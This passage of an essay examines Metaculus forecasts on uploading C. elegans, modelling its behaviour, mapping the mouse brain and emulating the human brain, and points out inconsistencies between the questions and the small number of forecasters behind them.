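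| Will someone publish an "exascale" volume of connectome by June 2031? | October 2025 | 27 | 58% |
| When will someone emulate a human brain in full? | October 2025 | 173 | November 2073 |

The forecast for Metaculus' upload question, *Before 2030, will C. elegans be uploaded* (2020), has hardly moved. In February 2025 it was still 30 percent, with a range of 23 to 40 percent, and only three more forecasters had joined by October. A 33 percent chance looks high now that the deadline is about three years away and no large worm project has started. It would make more sense if AI greatly sped up the laboratory work, or if the experts would accept much less than simulated worms that remember what the real ones learned.

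The forecasts for the worm's full behavior are hard to reconcile with that number. In October 2025 the median forecast on Metaculus was 2063, with a range from 2044 to after 2075. If 2044 marks the lower quartile, as is usual on the site, these forecasters gave less than a 25 percent chance of success before 2044. Other forecasters gave a 33 percent chance of an upload before 2030. Both forecasts can be right only if experts would accept an upload that didn't reproduce nearly all of the worm's behavior.

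That is quite possible, because the two questions have different criteria. Neuroscientists might accept a model that correctly predicts the effects of new stimulation even if its virtual worm never lays an egg. A full repertoire includes rare behaviors and behaviors that depend on hunger or experience, and someone has to decide what 90 percent accuracy means for each of them, since crawling correctly nine times out of ten is very different from performing nine out of ten behaviors.

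The forecasters are also different people, and there are very few of them. With ten participants, one or two newcomers can shift the median by years. The behavior forecast stood at 2059 at another point in October 2025. By August 2026, when four more people had joined, Metaculus' *When will a digital model of the C. elegans nervous system reproduce* had moved to 2050. Some of that 13-year change may reflect faster progress in AI, but some could be due to the new participants.

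The conditional questions bear most directly on the argument about neglect, because they assume funding. They come from a 2023 tournament that Metaculus ran with the Federation of American Scientists to help evaluate research proposals. Metaculus' *Assuming the neuronal input-output FRO is funded by 2025, will a model* (2023) concerns Körding's proposed project ("FRO" stands for focused research organization). Even with funding, forecasters gave the predictive model only a 25 percent chance before 2031, with a range of 20 to 33 percent, so they evidently didn't think neglect was the whole problem.

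Forecasters were much more confident about the tool than about the model. Metaculus' *Assuming the neuronal input-output FRO is funded by 2025, will a tool* (2023) has a forecast of 80 percent, with a range of 78 to 90 percent. If the model requires the tool, the two forecasts imply about a 31 percent chance of building the model once the tool exists. Most of the remaining difficulty would then lie in turning measurements into a working model, although the model question is strict because it requires a prediction for every neuron.

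Forecasters gave a predictive model with guaranteed funding a 25 percent chance, but gave an upload 33 percent, even though the upload had no guaranteed funding and its deadline was a year earlier. This is odd, because if an upload requires such a model and funding can only help, its chance should be at most 25 percent. Either the people answering the upload question had a looser standard in mind, or the two groups disagreed about the prospects.

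The conditional forecasts may never be scored, because they applied only if the worm got a focused research organization by the end of 2025, and that doesn't seem to have happened. In June 2026 Metaculus still showed 25 percent for the closed question. Forecasters in the tournament also predicted how judges in 2032 would rate the predictive model. Metaculus' *What will be the average impact score* has 6.68 for scientific impact but only 3.44 for social impact. That gap fits Dalrymple's point that worm research is hard to sell to funders who want medical benefits.

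Forecasts about the mouse are even scarcer. A Metaculus question asks when researchers will reach several milestones in mapping and reconstructing a mouse brain or a larger one, but only five people had made forecasts by October 2025, too few to be much use. The "exascale" question is a rough substitute. If "exascale" means an exabyte (a million terabytes), that is roughly the amount of data in an image of a whole mouse brain at 10 nanometers. On that reading, the 58 percent forecast looks too high, since no team has announced a finished scan of even 10 cubic millimeters.

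The median forecast in Metaculus' *When will the human brain first be successfully emulated in full* (2019) was November 2073, only ten years after the median for the worm at the time. Kaufman had calculated a gap of centuries. The forecast gap may be shorter because forecasters expect advanced AI to do much of the work on both. In Metaculus' *Will human brain emulation be the first successful route* (2016), 434 people gave emulation a 1 percent chance of producing human-level digital intelligence before other methods. If AI comes first and then solves brain emulation, human emulation could follow worm emulation quickly.

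The ten-year gap shouldn't be taken too literally, however. The range for the human brain begins in 2042, two years before the range for the worm's behavior. Together, the forecasts imply that an early human emulation is more likely than an early worm model, even though a team that could emulate a person could presumably model a worm soon afterward. The 173 people who answered one question and the ten who answered the other probably never compared their dates.
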